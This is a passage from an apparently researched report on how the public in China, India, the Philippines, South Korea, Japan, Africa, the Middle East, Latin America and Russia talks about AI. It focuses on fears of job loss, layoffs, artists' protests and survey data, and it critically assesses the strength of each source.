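Zhang describes the users as an "affective counterpublic under constraint", meaning that people with little say in policy can still gain influence by sharing strong emotions, even on a platform the state controls. The main example is the hashtag #AICheating, which drew 2.3 billion views and, according to Zhang, contributed to national reforms on academic integrity in 2024. Officials had their own reasons to dislike cheating, though, so this success is weak evidence of how a campaign against something the government wants would fare.

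### An earlier study of WeChat and Zhihu

Fear for humanity's future was easier to find in an older study, *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021). Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched WeChat and Zhihu posts published up to the end of 2020 for the phrases "AI ethics" and "AI morality". After removing duplicates, promotions and other unsuitable posts, they read 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu answers (three for each of 124 questions).

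Members of the general public wrote 65.3% of the Zhihu posts but only 6.3% of the WeChat articles, while researchers wrote 47.1% of the WeChat articles. In a later summary with the same title, Mao (2022) reports that WeChat authors mostly raised concerns such as responsibility, privacy and bias, and paid less attention to labour than to any other area. Zhihu users paid the most attention to labour and were particularly concerned about the future of humanity.

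Someone who read only WeChat would have thought that Chinese people discuss AI in much the same way as a European ethics committee. Mao thinks the results contradict the common belief that Chinese people are more positive about digital technology than Westerners are.

The study probably overstates how common fear for humanity was. Mao attributes this fear partly to a fascination with science fiction, and a search for "AI ethics" will find many people who enjoy philosophical questions. Zhihu also puts the most popular answers first, so taking three answers per question probably favoured dramatic ones. Some of the difference between platforms may come from how the researchers labelled posts, because they seem to have labelled one platform each after comparing their labels on only 20 posts per platform. But the study does show that people could express this fear on a large Chinese website and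 that at least some of their posts stayed online.

### From public worry to official response

Public anger about AI can also change what officials do. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked about a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks by how much each one worried them. Jobs rose from sixth to second. He calls the rankings very unscientific, but several influential people independently told him that the Wuhan argument had made officials take job losses more seriously. He thinks a government that censors so tightly becomes very aware of what makes people angry.

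In September 2020, an investigative article about delivery riders caused public outrage. The following summer, the government told platforms to loosen the time limits set by their algorithms, according to Stephen G.'s ChinaTalk article *China on AI Job Loss*. After the Xiaomi crash, regulators became more cautious about self-driving cars, and in December 2025 they approved only two of nine carmakers' applications, both for narrow trials. Regulators faced no comparable public reaction after the Aito crash, when posts about it disappeared.

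Chinese officials have made many promises about employment. The "AI+" plan, published in August 2025, called for assessments of AI's risk to jobs. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised documents on promoting employment in response to AI, but about two months later Sheehan had still seen nothing concrete from the ministry. In March the new five-year plan included a promise to address AI's effects on employment.

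The government has also warned employers, especially technology companies, against cutting jobs openly, according to The Next Web's *China’s state-run Workers’ Daily calls for a ‘dam’ to protect labour rights*. This may save some jobs, but it may also lead companies to let contracts expire quietly instead. There would then be fewer angry posts about layoffs, even if few jobs were saved.

Courts and arbitration panels have provided the most specific protection. In June 2026 a court in Guangzhou published the case of a graphic designer surnamed Wei, who had worked at a technology company for more than three years when AI took over his work. The company dismissed him with 41,000 yuan (about $6,000) in severance. Michigan Public reports that the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld a ruling that the dismissal was illegal and ordered the company to pay another 35,000 yuan.

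Chinese labour law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in the "objective circumstances" on which it was based. Wei's company argued that AI was such a change. The judge disagreed, writing that employers can't shift the risks of normal technological updates onto employees. She added that employers should offer affected workers training or another position before ending their contracts.

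A Beijing arbitrator had given fuller reasoning in a December 2025 case. Stephen G. reports that, in the arbitrator's view, a major change has to be unforeseeable and come from something like a natural disaster or a new government policy. The company had chosen to adopt AI, so it had to bear the consequences and pay the dismissed employee 791,815 yuan. In these cases, Chinese courts are treating the adoption of AI as an ordinary business decision rather than a special danger, so the employer can't use it to justify a dismissal.

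The rulings may do little to discourage layoffs. On Zhihu, many users argued that companies run little risk, because most workers won't go through a tedious arbitration that could harm their chances of another job. If a company dismissed ten people on the same terms as Wei and only one sued and won, it would pay an extra 35,000 yuan, or 3,500 yuan per dismissed worker. A technology worker in Hangzhou also won his case in 2026, but he is 35, which many Chinese technology companies consider too old to hire.

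State media praised the Beijing decision for giving workers peace of mind, turning a response to public worry into an official message. The publicity also gave Zhihu users an acceptable occasion to criticise employers and weak penalties, since they could do so while discussing a case the government had promoted. People who worry about AI catastrophe have no similar opening, because no court can rule on it and no ministry has promised them compensation.

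### Why there are so few posts about AI catastrophe

Posts about AI destroying or ruling humanity could be scarce in China because few people hold the fear or because something keeps it out of sight. Counting posts can't settle the matter, as these invented figures show:

| | Common but hidden | Rare but openly expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Users who hold the fear | 20% | 2% |
| Share of them who post about it | 10% | 50% |
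| Share of those who post whose posts survive | 50% | 100% |
| Users with a visible post | 1% | 1% |

The fear is ten times as common in the first case, but an observer would find the same number of people expressing it.

Wang argues that China's AI debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". In the United States, organisations, journalists and lawyers turn private worries into campaigns, but the Chinese government has dismantled most of the independent groups that could do the same. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found no non-governmental organisation focused on AI governance among the authors in their WeChat sample. So even if many people in China feared an AI catastrophe, nobody would be organising them or collecting their signatures.

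Wang's argument is strong for surveillance, where there are known cases of punishment, but weaker for AI catastrophe, because none of the censored articles she mentions were about it. The Zhihu discussions of *AI 2027* and of humanity's future stayed online long enough for others to read them. Chinese officials have also insisted for years that AI must remain controllable, so censors are unlikely to forbid the whole subject.

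People in China may also be less likely to hold the fear, or at least to give it much thought. openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism* links Chinese attitudes to memories of poverty and national humiliation and to a conviction that nobody can resist technological progress. Some Chinese people also regard warnings about human extinction as Western. But people who believe AI is unstoppable can still fear it, and they may not post about it because they think nothing can be done.

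On present evidence, deletion is probably not the main reason the fear is rarely visible. Some people hold it, as the Zhihu posts show, but most users seem to care less about it than about work. Still, existing studies can't rule out that self-censorship hides a lot of this fear.

Researchers could measure deletion directly. *Censored on WeChat* (Global Voices, 2019) describes how a team at the University of Hong Kong tracked more than 4,000 public WeChat accounts throughout 2018 and saved the posts that censors removed. A similar system could save new posts about AI and check a week later which had gone. Suppose 10% of posts about catastrophe disappeared, compared with 2% of posts about jobs from similar accounts. This would show that censors treat catastrophe as more sensitive, but 90% of the posts about it would remain. Censors would have to delete nine in ten to make the fear look ten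 times rarer than it is.

Tracking posts would miss opinions that people were too cautious to write down. A survey method called a list experiment could help measure them. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements about AI, and the second sees the same four plus a fifth, such as "AI may one day destroy humanity". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their opinion of any particular one. If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second's is 2.2, about 20% of people agree with the fifth statement.

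The researchers would then ask a third group directly whether they agreed with the same statement. If only 5% agreed openly, many people would be hiding the fear. If both methods gave 5%, few people would have it. With 1,000 people in each of the first two groups, the estimate could easily be off by about nine percentage points in either direction, so the experiment would need several thousand respondents. It would also need a polling company in China willing to run it.

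## How job markets shape the fear in India, South-East Asia, South Korea and Japan

The governments of India, the Philippines, South Korea and Japan remove far less of what people write about AI than China's does, so online fear in these countries is easier to compare with what is happening to jobs. In India and the Philippines, much of the fear comes from programmers and call-centre agents who serve foreign clients. In South Korea it centres on young people looking for a first job, and in Japan illustrators and voice actors have protested most visibly.

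### India's software and office exports

India's best-known white-collar employers write software and run back offices for foreign companies. Estimates of their workforce range from 5.4 million, in *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026), to 8 million, from the government think tank NITI Aayog for 2023, probably because the two sources define the industry differently. According to The News Minute's *Will AI replace me?*, NITI Aayog estimated that AI could reduce the workforce from 8 million to 6 million by 2031. Even 8 million is only a little over 1% of India's workers, but the industry used to hire hundreds of thousands of graduates, and a job there was a safe route to a good income.

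India ranks only 123rd of 149 countries in exposure to AI, a measure of how much of people's work the technology could do or speed up. But its software and back-office companies have a disproportionate share of the exposed jobs. The Indians with the most to fear are therefore also among the most likely to write about AI in English on Reddit or X. Many others have no opinion yet. Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries* (2026) reports that 39% of Indians in Pew's 2026 survey had heard nothing about AI.

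The white paper *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) argues that AI usually automates some of a job's tasks and rarely all of them. It identifies entry-level jobs, which are already scarce, as especially at risk. Business Today's *No jobs, no security* (2026) reports that India has too few jobs for its educated young people, partly because of AI and partly because millions of government posts are vacant. Indian graduates may therefore blame AI for a job shortage that would exist without it.

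### The reaction to the TCS job cuts

On 27 July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest private employer, announced that it would cut about 2% of its workforce, or some 12,000 people. Sam (2025) reported in *'TCS Like A Govt Job But...'* that social media users raised concerns about AI's growing role the same day. The headline compares working at TCS to a government job, which in India means a job for life.

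Reddit users were also upset about losing that security. One asked why anyone would join TCS now, since job security had been its only selling point, according to Republic World's *TCS Job Cuts* (2025). Another wrote that AI "can replace 75% people like me in Indian WHICH companies" (WHICH is an acronym for the big outsourcing firms). This user had new teammates who needed help with basics such as reading logs, and thought AI was already better. The comment clearly expresses an industry worker's fear of being replaced, although a newspaper chose it from a long thread.

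TCS denied that AI was the direct reason for the cuts, according to Fierce Network's *TCS layoffs signal AI-driven shift in India’s IT industry*. The stockbroker Zerodha found this plausible in a newsletter, because many of those dismissed seemed to be project managers with 10 to 20 years of experience, while AI would be expected to replace beginners first.

But managers can lose their jobs because of AI even if it can't do their work. Clients who know that AI speeds up programming ask for lower prices, so an outsourcing company has to do the same work with fewer people. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies described this pressure in August 2025, according to Deccan Herald. Cutting expensive middle managers is then an obvious way to save money. TCS and six rivals together employed more than 430,000 people with 13 to 25 years of experience.

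By late September, online rumours had inflated the number of planned cuts, according to The Week's *TCS layoffs row* (2025). On 10 October, TCS's results showed 19,755 fewer employees than three months earlier. Bloomberg's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025) notes that this figure includes people who left voluntarily. But Indian companies also press employees to resign, so voluntary departures are hard to tell apart from layoffs. People therefore had some reason to distrust the official figure of 12,000, even if the rumours were exaggerated.

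### What developers wrote after later layoffs

An anonymous Reddit post in October 2025 claimed that the head of an Indian technology company had bullied a senior employee for not using AI. According to the post, the boss had 15 to 20 AI tools of his own and planned to replace experienced developers with junior staff and interns. Storyboard18's *Reddit post sparks debate on AI and job security* (2025) describes the argument that followed. Nobody outside the company can check the story, but it suggests why experienced developers, who hear that a beginner with AI is cheaper, are anxious along with the beginners, who hear that AI does their tasks.

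Almost a year later, Hindustan Times' *IT employee warns of job uncertainty after colleague is benched* (2026) reported a post with the opposite warning, that depending too much on AI can hurt. An IT worker wrote that a colleague had relied heavily on AI and performed poorly, and that the company had then put the colleague "on the bench", meaning on the payroll without a project. Developers who follow such threads read warnings that using AI too little or too much could end their careers.

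On 31 March 2026 the American software company Oracle dismissed 10,000 to 12,000 people in India. One was Akanksha, a 24-year-old in Bengaluru who had thought she was safe because she was the only developer working on a feature that mattered to a client. The News Minute also interviewed Kailash Raj, an engineer at another company who still had his job. Test code that used to take him days now took an AI assistant minutes, and he said it made him feel "kind of useless". Half his team had lost their jobs the year before without explanation, so he feared being dismissed as well as becoming obsolete.

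AI training did not protect everyone from losing their job. For *IT layoffs* (May 2026), Deccan Herald interviewed people dismissed by TCS, Amazon and Oracle, many of whom had completed all the AI training their employers required. One former Oracle employee earned new certificates after his dismissal and sent about 50 applications, but no company called him back.

Some posts about layoffs are mainly practical. When the chipmaker Qualcomm began cutting jobs in India in November 2026, employees compared severance packages on Reddit (Gupta, 2026, *IT layoffs*). The company had not confirmed the details, and the employees were trying to find out how much they were owed.

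In July 2026, a poll on Blind, a site where employees post anonymously, asked 1,552 professionals in India whether they expected layoffs or a major headcount cut in their team within three to six months. Among those who work on AI and machine learning, 66% did. The headline of Financial Express' *66% of Indian techies expect layoffs, most fear hiring freeze* gives the impression that this figure covers everyone polled. Among engineers the figure was 58%, and only 24% of engineers thought a cut very likely, the lowest share of any group.

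### What happened to jobs in Indian IT

*AI and Jobs*, from the Indian economic research institute ICRIER, surveyed 651 IT firms between November 2025 and January 2026. It found a modest slowdown in hiring, mostly at entry level, but no large-scale job losses. Demand grew most for the occupations most exposed to AI. An independent repeat would be useful because OpenAI, which sells AI to such firms, supported the study, according to Panchbhai's *India’s IT Industry Adopts Generative AI While Avoiding Large-Scale Job Losses*.

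*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* compares 13 listed companies before and after ChatGPT appeared. Workforce growth slowed from 8.3% a year to 3.1% at companies whose work was highly exposed to AI, but stayed near 7.7% at less exposed engineering companies. After controlling for fixed differences between companies and shared shocks, the estimated effect is close to zero and imprecise. It becomes larger and statistically significant when only the better-quality data are included. With only 13 companies, one client's budget cuts could change the result a lot, and the study has not been peer reviewed.

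TCS is hiring again. It had 598,056 employees in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *TCS hiring rebounds, AI drives shift*, which was more than it had a year earlier but still about 15,000 fewer than before the cuts. The new jobs don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, said in Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* that losses were concentrated among people with 5 to 12 years of experience in manual testing, maintenance and routine support. Hiring for AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity was growing by about 16% a year. Manual testers can therefore still have good reason to worry while the industry recovers.

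### Call centres in the Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.9 million people, mostly in call centres and similar customer services. Paul Ponce, a night-shift agent in Greater Manila, told CNA in *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* that the job had paid for a house and private schools for his four children. His company now has an AI assistant, and he noticed that the human agents have nothing to do when it solves a customer's problem.

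One Filipino worker's prediction on Reddit that "AI will replace the BPO [business process outsourcing] industry" started a heated discussion, according to Nearshore Americas' *Call Center Crisis*. The article adds that agents reportedly see robots as their real bosses. Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry* reports that AI tools monitor an agent's tone, pitch and choice of words, and that tasks once limited to 200 seconds must now be finished in 170. As with delivery riders, managers choose these limits, so the complaint is partly about the employer. But a call-centre agent can fear both being ruled and being replaced by AI, because the software that supervises her may also be learning to do her job.

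Clouie, who trains call-centre workers, told Davao Today, "40 percent of me is kind of scared." She was teaching herself Excel formulas because she felt she had to compete with AI. Aljun, a customer service representative, thought AI could handle routine requests but lacked empathy, so customers didn't feel helped. Many people reassure themselves with that argument, but it works only if companies will pay for empathy.

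Some people with the most direct experience have reasons not to post. Former outsourcing employees who spoke to the BBC had signed confidentiality agreements in exchange for severance pay and feared that speaking openly would hurt their chances of another job. One of them, a content writer whom the BBC calls Lisa, had to edit AI-generated material. She says in *'I feel like I dug my own grave'*, MyJoyOnline's repost of the BBC's report, that she believes this work helped to train her replacement. Philippine posts may therefore underrepresent people who have already lost their jobs, compared with agents who expect to lose theirs.

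The fear has also led to organised action. In November 2026 a workers' group threatened a national stoppage called the "National Day to Disconnect", according to Daily Tribune's *BPO employees to halt work if AI threats not resolved* (2026). The group demanded retraining, income protection and fair redeployment after account closures and restructuring reportedly affected more than 1,000 workers at the outsourcing company TaskUs. It expected just over 100 people at its first assembly, so the threat is better evidence of the organisers' anger than of how many agents would take part.

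Philippine contact centres and related services added about 60,000 jobs in 2025, a rise of 4%, according to SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI*. The figures come from the industry's own association, which considers them evidence against the fear of displacement. The economist Punongbayan, however, points out in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* that a company can cut some jobs while creating others, and that it might have hired even more people without automation. A chat agent who loses her job benefits from a new vacancy for an AI supervisor only if she can get it.

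### Studies of Indonesian posts, and the fear of becoming obsolete

In *Analisis Sentimen Ancaman Disrupsi Pekerjaan Akibat Kecerdasan Buatan di Media Sosial YouTube*, the Indonesian researchers Maharani, Annisaa’ and colleagues (2026) used a support vector machine, a classifier that learns from labelled examples, to analyse the sentiment of YouTube comments about AI as a threat to jobs. Selecting comments on this subject makes worried ones more likely, as with the Weibo posts about unemployment.

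Posts about AI as a creative tool can look much more positive. An Indonesian analysis of 1,545 X posts from June 2025 about AI in animation labelled 935 positive and 225 negative. It used VADER, which relies on an English word list and is poorly suited to Indonesian unless someone translates the posts first. Some posts may also have scored as positive only because the writer enjoyed a cartoon.

VADER can mislead in English too. *Algorithmic anxiety* (2026) examined 1,454 Reddit accounts of losing work to AI, without focusing on any one country. VADER rated 52% of the sentiment as positive, but the paper also reports a significant amount of negative sentiment beneath this apparent optimism.

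Newspapers and websites in the region have started using the term FOBO (fear of becoming obsolete), often with foreign examples. The Vietnamese newspaper Lao Động drew mainly on Singapore, where nine in ten respondents to a quick survey in June 2024 felt pressure to master AI. One of its examples is a 52-year-old editor who went back to university and found the online learning system harder than the lessons. ED Times' *Move Aside FOMO, Learn What FOBO Means* (2026), written for young Indians, relies mostly on American figures. These articles show that journalists think their readers will recognise the fear, but they are much weaker evidence of it than posts by Vietnamese or Indian workers.

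Lao Động presents older workers as the ones struggling to keep up, but in Pew's survey young Singaporeans were 24 percentage points more likely than people over 50 to expect fewer jobs. The gap was 25 points in the Philippines, according to ETV Bharat's *AI And Its Impact On Jobs* (2026). Both can be true, since older people may find new tools harder to learn, while younger people have more years of work ahead and often still need to find a job.

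### South Korea: from AlphaGo to the first job

In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol lost 4–1 in Seoul to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. South Korea has professional Go players and Go television channels, and huge numbers of people followed the games live. After losing the third game, which decided the match, Lee said that he had been defeated, not humanity. Koreans called this the "AlphaGo shock", and within days the government promised one trillion won (about $860 million) for AI over five years.

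Few South Koreans had reason to expect AlphaGo to take their jobs. The match was frightening because a machine had beaten a national champion at a game that seemed to need intuition. It could raise worries about work, human worth or who would be in charge, and later research did not always separate these. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), an eight-country survey that included South Korea, put the answers "AI replaces humans" and "AI takes over" in the same "worrying" group as privacy and creepiness, so the size of that group can't show whether fear of replacement or fear of takeover was more common.

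In South Korea, the current worry is about young people's jobs. The Bank of Korea reported in October 2025 that people aged 15 to 29 had lost about 211,000 jobs in three years, 208,000 of them in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment of people in their fifties rose over the same period, including in exposed industries. The bank argued that AI can more easily do the textbook tasks given to beginners than work that depends on experience. The country's shrinking young population would also reduce the number of young workers, but that alone doesn't explain why almost all the losses were in exposed industries.

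A young Korean who can't find a first job therefore has no single event to discuss, unlike someone who watched Lee lose. A company that doesn't advertise a vacancy also gets less news coverage than one that dismisses 12,000 people, so many of those affected may never know whether AI played a part.

This helps explain why few South Koreans are mainly concerned about AI even though 76% expect it to reduce jobs. If the losses fall on people who have not been hired yet, an older employee can expect them without feeling threatened. In *Public Perception of AI* (2024), South Koreans were among the most worried about AI replacing their jobs, but they were also well above average in seeing AI as a tool for solving problems. The country's chipmakers sell the memory that AI data centres need, so AI can make exporters richer even if it threatens office jobs.

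Asking South Koreans who they think will lose work could test these explanations. If the first is right, people with secure jobs should mostly name the young, and jobseekers should be more concerned about AI than employees of the same age. If jobseekers and these employees are equally relaxed, hope of economic gains would be a better explanation.

### Japan: a labour shortage and angry artists

Japan is short of workers. Nearly three in ten people are over 65, unemployment was around 2.5% in 2025, and employers struggle to find carers, builders and drivers. Yet 47% of Japanese respondents in *Public Perception of AI* worried about AI replacing their jobs, close to the average of 48% across the countries surveyed. The shortage doesn't seem to remove the worry, although it may make losing a job less frightening for people who could easily find another.

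Japan's shortage of bus drivers does little to help its illustrators. In August 2022 a Japanese company launched mimic, a service that learned an artist's style from a small set of drawings and made new pictures in that style. Artists objected on Twitter that anyone could upload somebody else's work, and the company suspended the service about a day later. Many illustrators added a notice to their profiles forbidding the use of their pictures to train AI.

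Such a notice has limited legal force. Since 2019 Japanese copyright law has allowed people to use works for data analysis without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. When the Agency for Cultural Affairs asked for comments on AI and copyright in early 2024, it received nearly 25,000. The response shows that artists and their supporters were unusually determined, but an organised online campaign can produce that many comments even if most of the public doesn't care.

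In October 2024, 26 Japanese voice actors, including stars of popular anime series, began a video campaign against the unauthorised use of their voices. Their slogan, "No More Mudan Seisei AI", means "no more unauthorised generative AI". As in the case of the Chinese AI actors, asking for permission would not stop voice actors worrying about losing roles.

Japanese artists seem to worry about both their rights and their work. In a 2023 survey of about 25,000 people by the association Arts Workers Japan, more than nine in ten feared that AI would infringe rights, and nearly six in ten feared losing work. People who felt strongly were probably more likely to answer, so these shares are probably too high for artists in general. The protest is also weak evidence of how Japanese office workers feel. Attitudes to robots, which writers often use to explain Japanese calm about technology, don't explain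 why illustrators are angry.

### Exposure, youth unemployment or news of layoffs?

Exposure to AI predicts fairly well which occupations protest. Programmers, call-centre agents, illustrators and voice actors sell work that AI can now imitate. Exposure predicts less well which countries or colleagues are most worried. Discussion was loud in India's most exposed industry despite the country's low national ranking. In the Blind poll, engineers were less worried than sales and marketing staff, even though writing code is one of the tasks that AI does best.

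Youth unemployment does not explain the differences between countries well either. India's official labour survey put unemployment among people aged 15 to 29 at about 15% in mid-2025, compared with around 6% in South Korea. Yet South Koreans were far more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. South Korea's official rate leaves out young people who have stopped looking for work, but including them would probably not raise it above India's. Age matters more within countries. In India, for example, 33% of people under 35 expected fewer jobs, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over.

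News of layoffs best explains when Indian discussion surges. Threads about AI followed the cuts at TCS, for example. In the Blind poll, taken a few months after Oracle's layoffs, 80% of Oracle employees in India expected a cut in their team, compared with 9% at the Indian software company Zoho. These groups may be small, and Oracle's employees may just have been making a sensible prediction about their company. Respondents also cited hiring freezes (27%) more often than formal layoff announcements (9%) as a warning sign.

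Journalists also make the link with layoffs look stronger than it is, because they look for worried posts on the day a company cuts jobs and seldom quote the same forum in a quiet week. Fear of AI can also spread without layoffs. A new product set off the illustrators' protest in Japan, and a Go match caused the AlphaGo shock in South Korea. To measure the effect of layoffs, researchers would need to collect posts from the same forums every day and see how much the share of posts about AI changes after each announcement.

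National unemployment is a poor test of whether these fears are justified. According to Fortune, the economist Torsten Slok argued in August 2026 that large-scale displacement of white-collar workers by AI would show first in India and the Philippines, where unemployment has fallen since 2021. But India has around 600 million workers, so if a million IT workers lost their jobs and found no others, its unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. In the Philippines, 300,000 lost outsourcing jobs would be about 0.7% of total employment. Hiring in other industries could easily hide either loss, so Slok's figures are evidence against a national jobs crisis but don't show whether a tester in Bengaluru or a chat agent in Manila is right to be afraid.

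## Hope, distrust and thin evidence in Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and Russian-speaking countries

Researchers in Russia have sorted more than a million online messages about technology, and Russian pollsters ask about AI several times a year. Comparable evidence from Africa, the Middle East and Latin America is hard to find, so much of what follows about them comes from a few survey answers and from workers who organised to complain. In all four regions, it matters whether people expect the machines, the foreign companies that make them, or their own government to hold the power.

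### Hope in Nigeria and Ghana

In Pew's 2026 survey, Nigerians and Ghanaians were more likely to be mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned, according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026) on the Russian news site APN. But only 27% of Ghanaians and 25% of Nigerians were mainly excited.

One likely reason is the kind of work people do. More than nine in ten Nigerian workers have informal jobs, such as market trading or repairs, according to the national statistics office. A chatbot can't run a market stall, and a stallholder has no employer who could lay her off. She might even gain from an AI assistant that helps with her accounts. If this explanation is right, office workers in Lagos should be more concerned about AI than traders there.

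Some Nigerians were already uneasy about AI before ChatGPT. One participant in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* expected AI to "bring the dawn of a new age", but another was a little afraid because they didn't know AI's limit, or whether it had one. The second answer is closer to a fear of being ruled by AI than to a worry about jobs. Two quoted answers can't show how common either view was, and good counts of what Nigerians, Kenyans or South Africans post about AI are hard to find.

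### Data labellers and content moderators in Kenya

In Kenya, AI has created jobs as well as threatening them. Data labellers mark up text and images to train AI models, and content moderators check social media posts for violence and abuse. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the outsourcing company Sama had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label text for OpenAI. The text included descriptions of child abuse and suicide, which OpenAI wanted to teach its software to filter out. Workers told the magazine the job had scarred them.

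In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. A year later, 97 Kenyan labellers and moderators told US President Joe Biden in a letter that their working conditions amounted to "modern day slavery". In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, had already stopped offering tasks in Kenya, and people who relied on it lost their income at short notice.

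Language models can now do some labelling, so these workers have reason to fear replacement too. But their best-documented complaints are about the companies that decided their pay, what they had to read and when the work stopped. People who sign open letters are probably angrier than those who don't, so the letter is weak evidence of how Kenyan labellers in general see AI.

### Arabic posts and religious authority

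In *ChatGPT across Arabic Twitter*, Al-Khalifa and colleagues (2023) used software to classify the sentiment of 34,760 early Arabic tweets about ChatGPT. It rated nearly 93% of them as neutral, so at most about 7% were rated negative. As on Weibo, neutral posts can still express fear, and a negative tweet may only complain that ChatGPT gives bad answers. When the researchers sorted the tweets by topic, they found worries about fake content and ethical risks.

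Figures like these are harder to find for Turkish and Persian. Iran's government blocks X and Telegram, so Iranians need software that bypasses the block to post there, and those who do are unlikely to be typical of Iranians generally.

People in Iran's religious institutions have discussed how much authority a machine should have. In 2023 Mohammad Ghotbi, who ran a technology centre in the seminary city of Qom, told the Financial Times that robots couldn't replace senior clerics. He thought they could help a cleric issue a fatwa, a religious ruling, in five hours instead of fifty days. He would accept the machine as an assistant if a person makes the decisions, which doesn't necessarily mean he fears AI.

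Iranians also have reason to worry about how their own government uses AI. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance of a Tehran university to identify women not wearing the compulsory headscarf. A student might fear the software, but it enforces a rule that officials wrote.

### Voice actors in Brazil and Mexico

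The evidence on whether Brazilians are more hopeful or fearful about AI is mixed. In Pew's survey, 52% of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI, as many as in the United States, but Public First found Brazil among the countries most positive about how AI will affect society. A Brazilian quoted in the eight-country survey from before ChatGPT felt fear, curiosity and concern at the same time.

As in Japan, the most visible protests in Latin America have come from voice actors. Brazilian dubbing actors campaigned in 2024 under the name Dublagem Viva ("living dubbing") for a law to regulate AI voices. In March 2025 Amazon began testing AI dubbing into English and Latin American Spanish. It said it would use the technology only for films and series that would otherwise not be dubbed, so no actor would lose an existing role. Actors could still reasonably fear that the company would later use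 it more widely.

Voice actors in Mexico City protested that July after Mexico's electoral institute published a video with an AI copy of the voice of José Lavat, a well-known actor who had died in 2018. Because the institute is a Mexican public body, voice actors can't assume that only foreign companies will copy their voices.

Call-centre workers in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico do much the same work as the agents in Manila and may well share their fears. There is little evidence of what they post, perhaps because voice actors are better at attracting attention.

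### What Russians post about AI

The Higher School of Economics, a university in Moscow, and the pollster Romir study what Russians read and write online and what they say in surveys. For their 2025 report, *Информационные технологии в восприятии россиян*, they collected 1.1 million messages that 460,000 authors published between February 2024 and February 2025. They used a language model to find the most common worries and checked a random selection of messages by hand. The most common worry was AI's effect on the job market (29.6% of messages), followed by threats to life (18.7%) and a possible AI uprising (13.7%). Control over people's private lives accounted for 10.8%.

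In the first edition of the study (2024), an uprising accounted for 3.8%, compared with 13.7% for fear of AI rule in 2025, but the researchers probably counted differently. The 2024 shares add up to 100%, so each message apparently went into a single category, whereas the 2025 shares add up to about 200%, so one message could count towards two or more. Halving the 2025 figure to adjust for this gives about 7%. In 2024, some of those messages might have gone into a separate category for AI getting out of control, which held 7.3% and is missing from the 2025 list. The researchers concluded that fear of AI getting out of control was fading, because publications about it had fallen by 49%.

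The 2025 percentages also don't match the stated total. The researchers counted 30,041 publications about AI replacing doctors and gave their share as 9.9%, which implies a total of about 303,000 rather than 1.1 million. The order of the topics is therefore more reliable than the exact figures. The collection also includes online news articles, so journalists wrote some of the messages about an uprising.

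Telegram's large news channels are much less alarming. *Медиаобраз феномена искусственный интеллект в новостных Telegram-каналах* (Гончарова, Липатова and Напреенко, 2025) examined 212 posts about AI from four channels in 2024. Software rated 82% to 90% of the content as neutral, and the channels often presented AI as a helper. One post rated neutral reported that a neural network can detect cancer with 96% accuracy, which most readers would consider good news. Half of the posts came from the state agency RIA Novosti. The study didn't cover the comments, where subscribers would be more likely to express their own fears.

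### Fear of losing work in Russian polls

Jobs dominate online messages, but they worry Russians less in surveys. In the 2025 survey by the Higher School of Economics and Romir, 29.1% worried that technology would replace them or people close to them at work, down 5.4 percentage points from a year before. In a June 2026 survey of 1,100 people by the AI company MWS AI, only 9% named losing their job as a fear, while 40% named dependence on AI and 28% named surveillance, according to Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Россияне больше боятся впасть в зависимость от ИИ* (2026). Together with the remaining answers, these shares add up to about 100%, so people apparently chose only their main fear, and many of those who chose dependence may also worry about their jobs.

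VCIOM, a state-owned pollster, found that 25% of Russian internet users were more concerned than excited about AI, half the share among Americans. Its researcher Ksenia Demina told Mail.ru that AI still had little visible effect on Russians' work, while Americans and Chinese were seeing layoffs (*ВЦИОМ нашел отличия в отношении к ИИ у россиян и американцев*, 2026). She expected something similar to happen in Russia eventually.

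Data from the Russian Academy of Sciences partly support her. In *Экспансия искусственного интеллекта*, Levashov and Grebnyak (2024) found that 63.5% of people who used AI for work thought it might shrink Russia's job market, compared with 46% of those who knew about AI but didn't use it. Across all respondents, the share who saw this danger fell from 55% in 2023 to 44% in 2024. But people mostly became unsure rather than confident that there was no danger, as the unsure share rose from 21% to 33%. Among those with an opinion, the share who saw a danger fell only from 70% to 66%.

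Longer trends depend on how pollsters ask. In telephone surveys reported in CNews' *Половина россиян не доверяет ИИ* (2025), the share who feared that AI would replace people was 30% in 2019 and 28% in 2025, with little change after ChatGPT appeared. RB.RU's *Треть россиян боится развития ИИ, половина не боится ничего* reports another poll, in which people said what areas of science frightened them. In 2025, 27% named AI, up from 15% a year earlier, and their fears included job losses and enslavement by robots. Both results could be right if AI now comes to mind more easily without frightening many more people. The second is harder to judge because RB.RU doesn't name the pollster.

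### Machines in charge, or people using machines?

The survey by the Higher School of Economics and Romir is unusually useful for studying fears about power because it distinguishes between machines taking over and people misusing them. The 2,500 respondents were aged 18 to 65 and fairly advanced users of technology. They rated how much each scenario worried them and said whether they thought it was possible.

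| Scenario | Worried | Think it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations or countries use technology maliciously or unethically | 49.5% | 56.7% |
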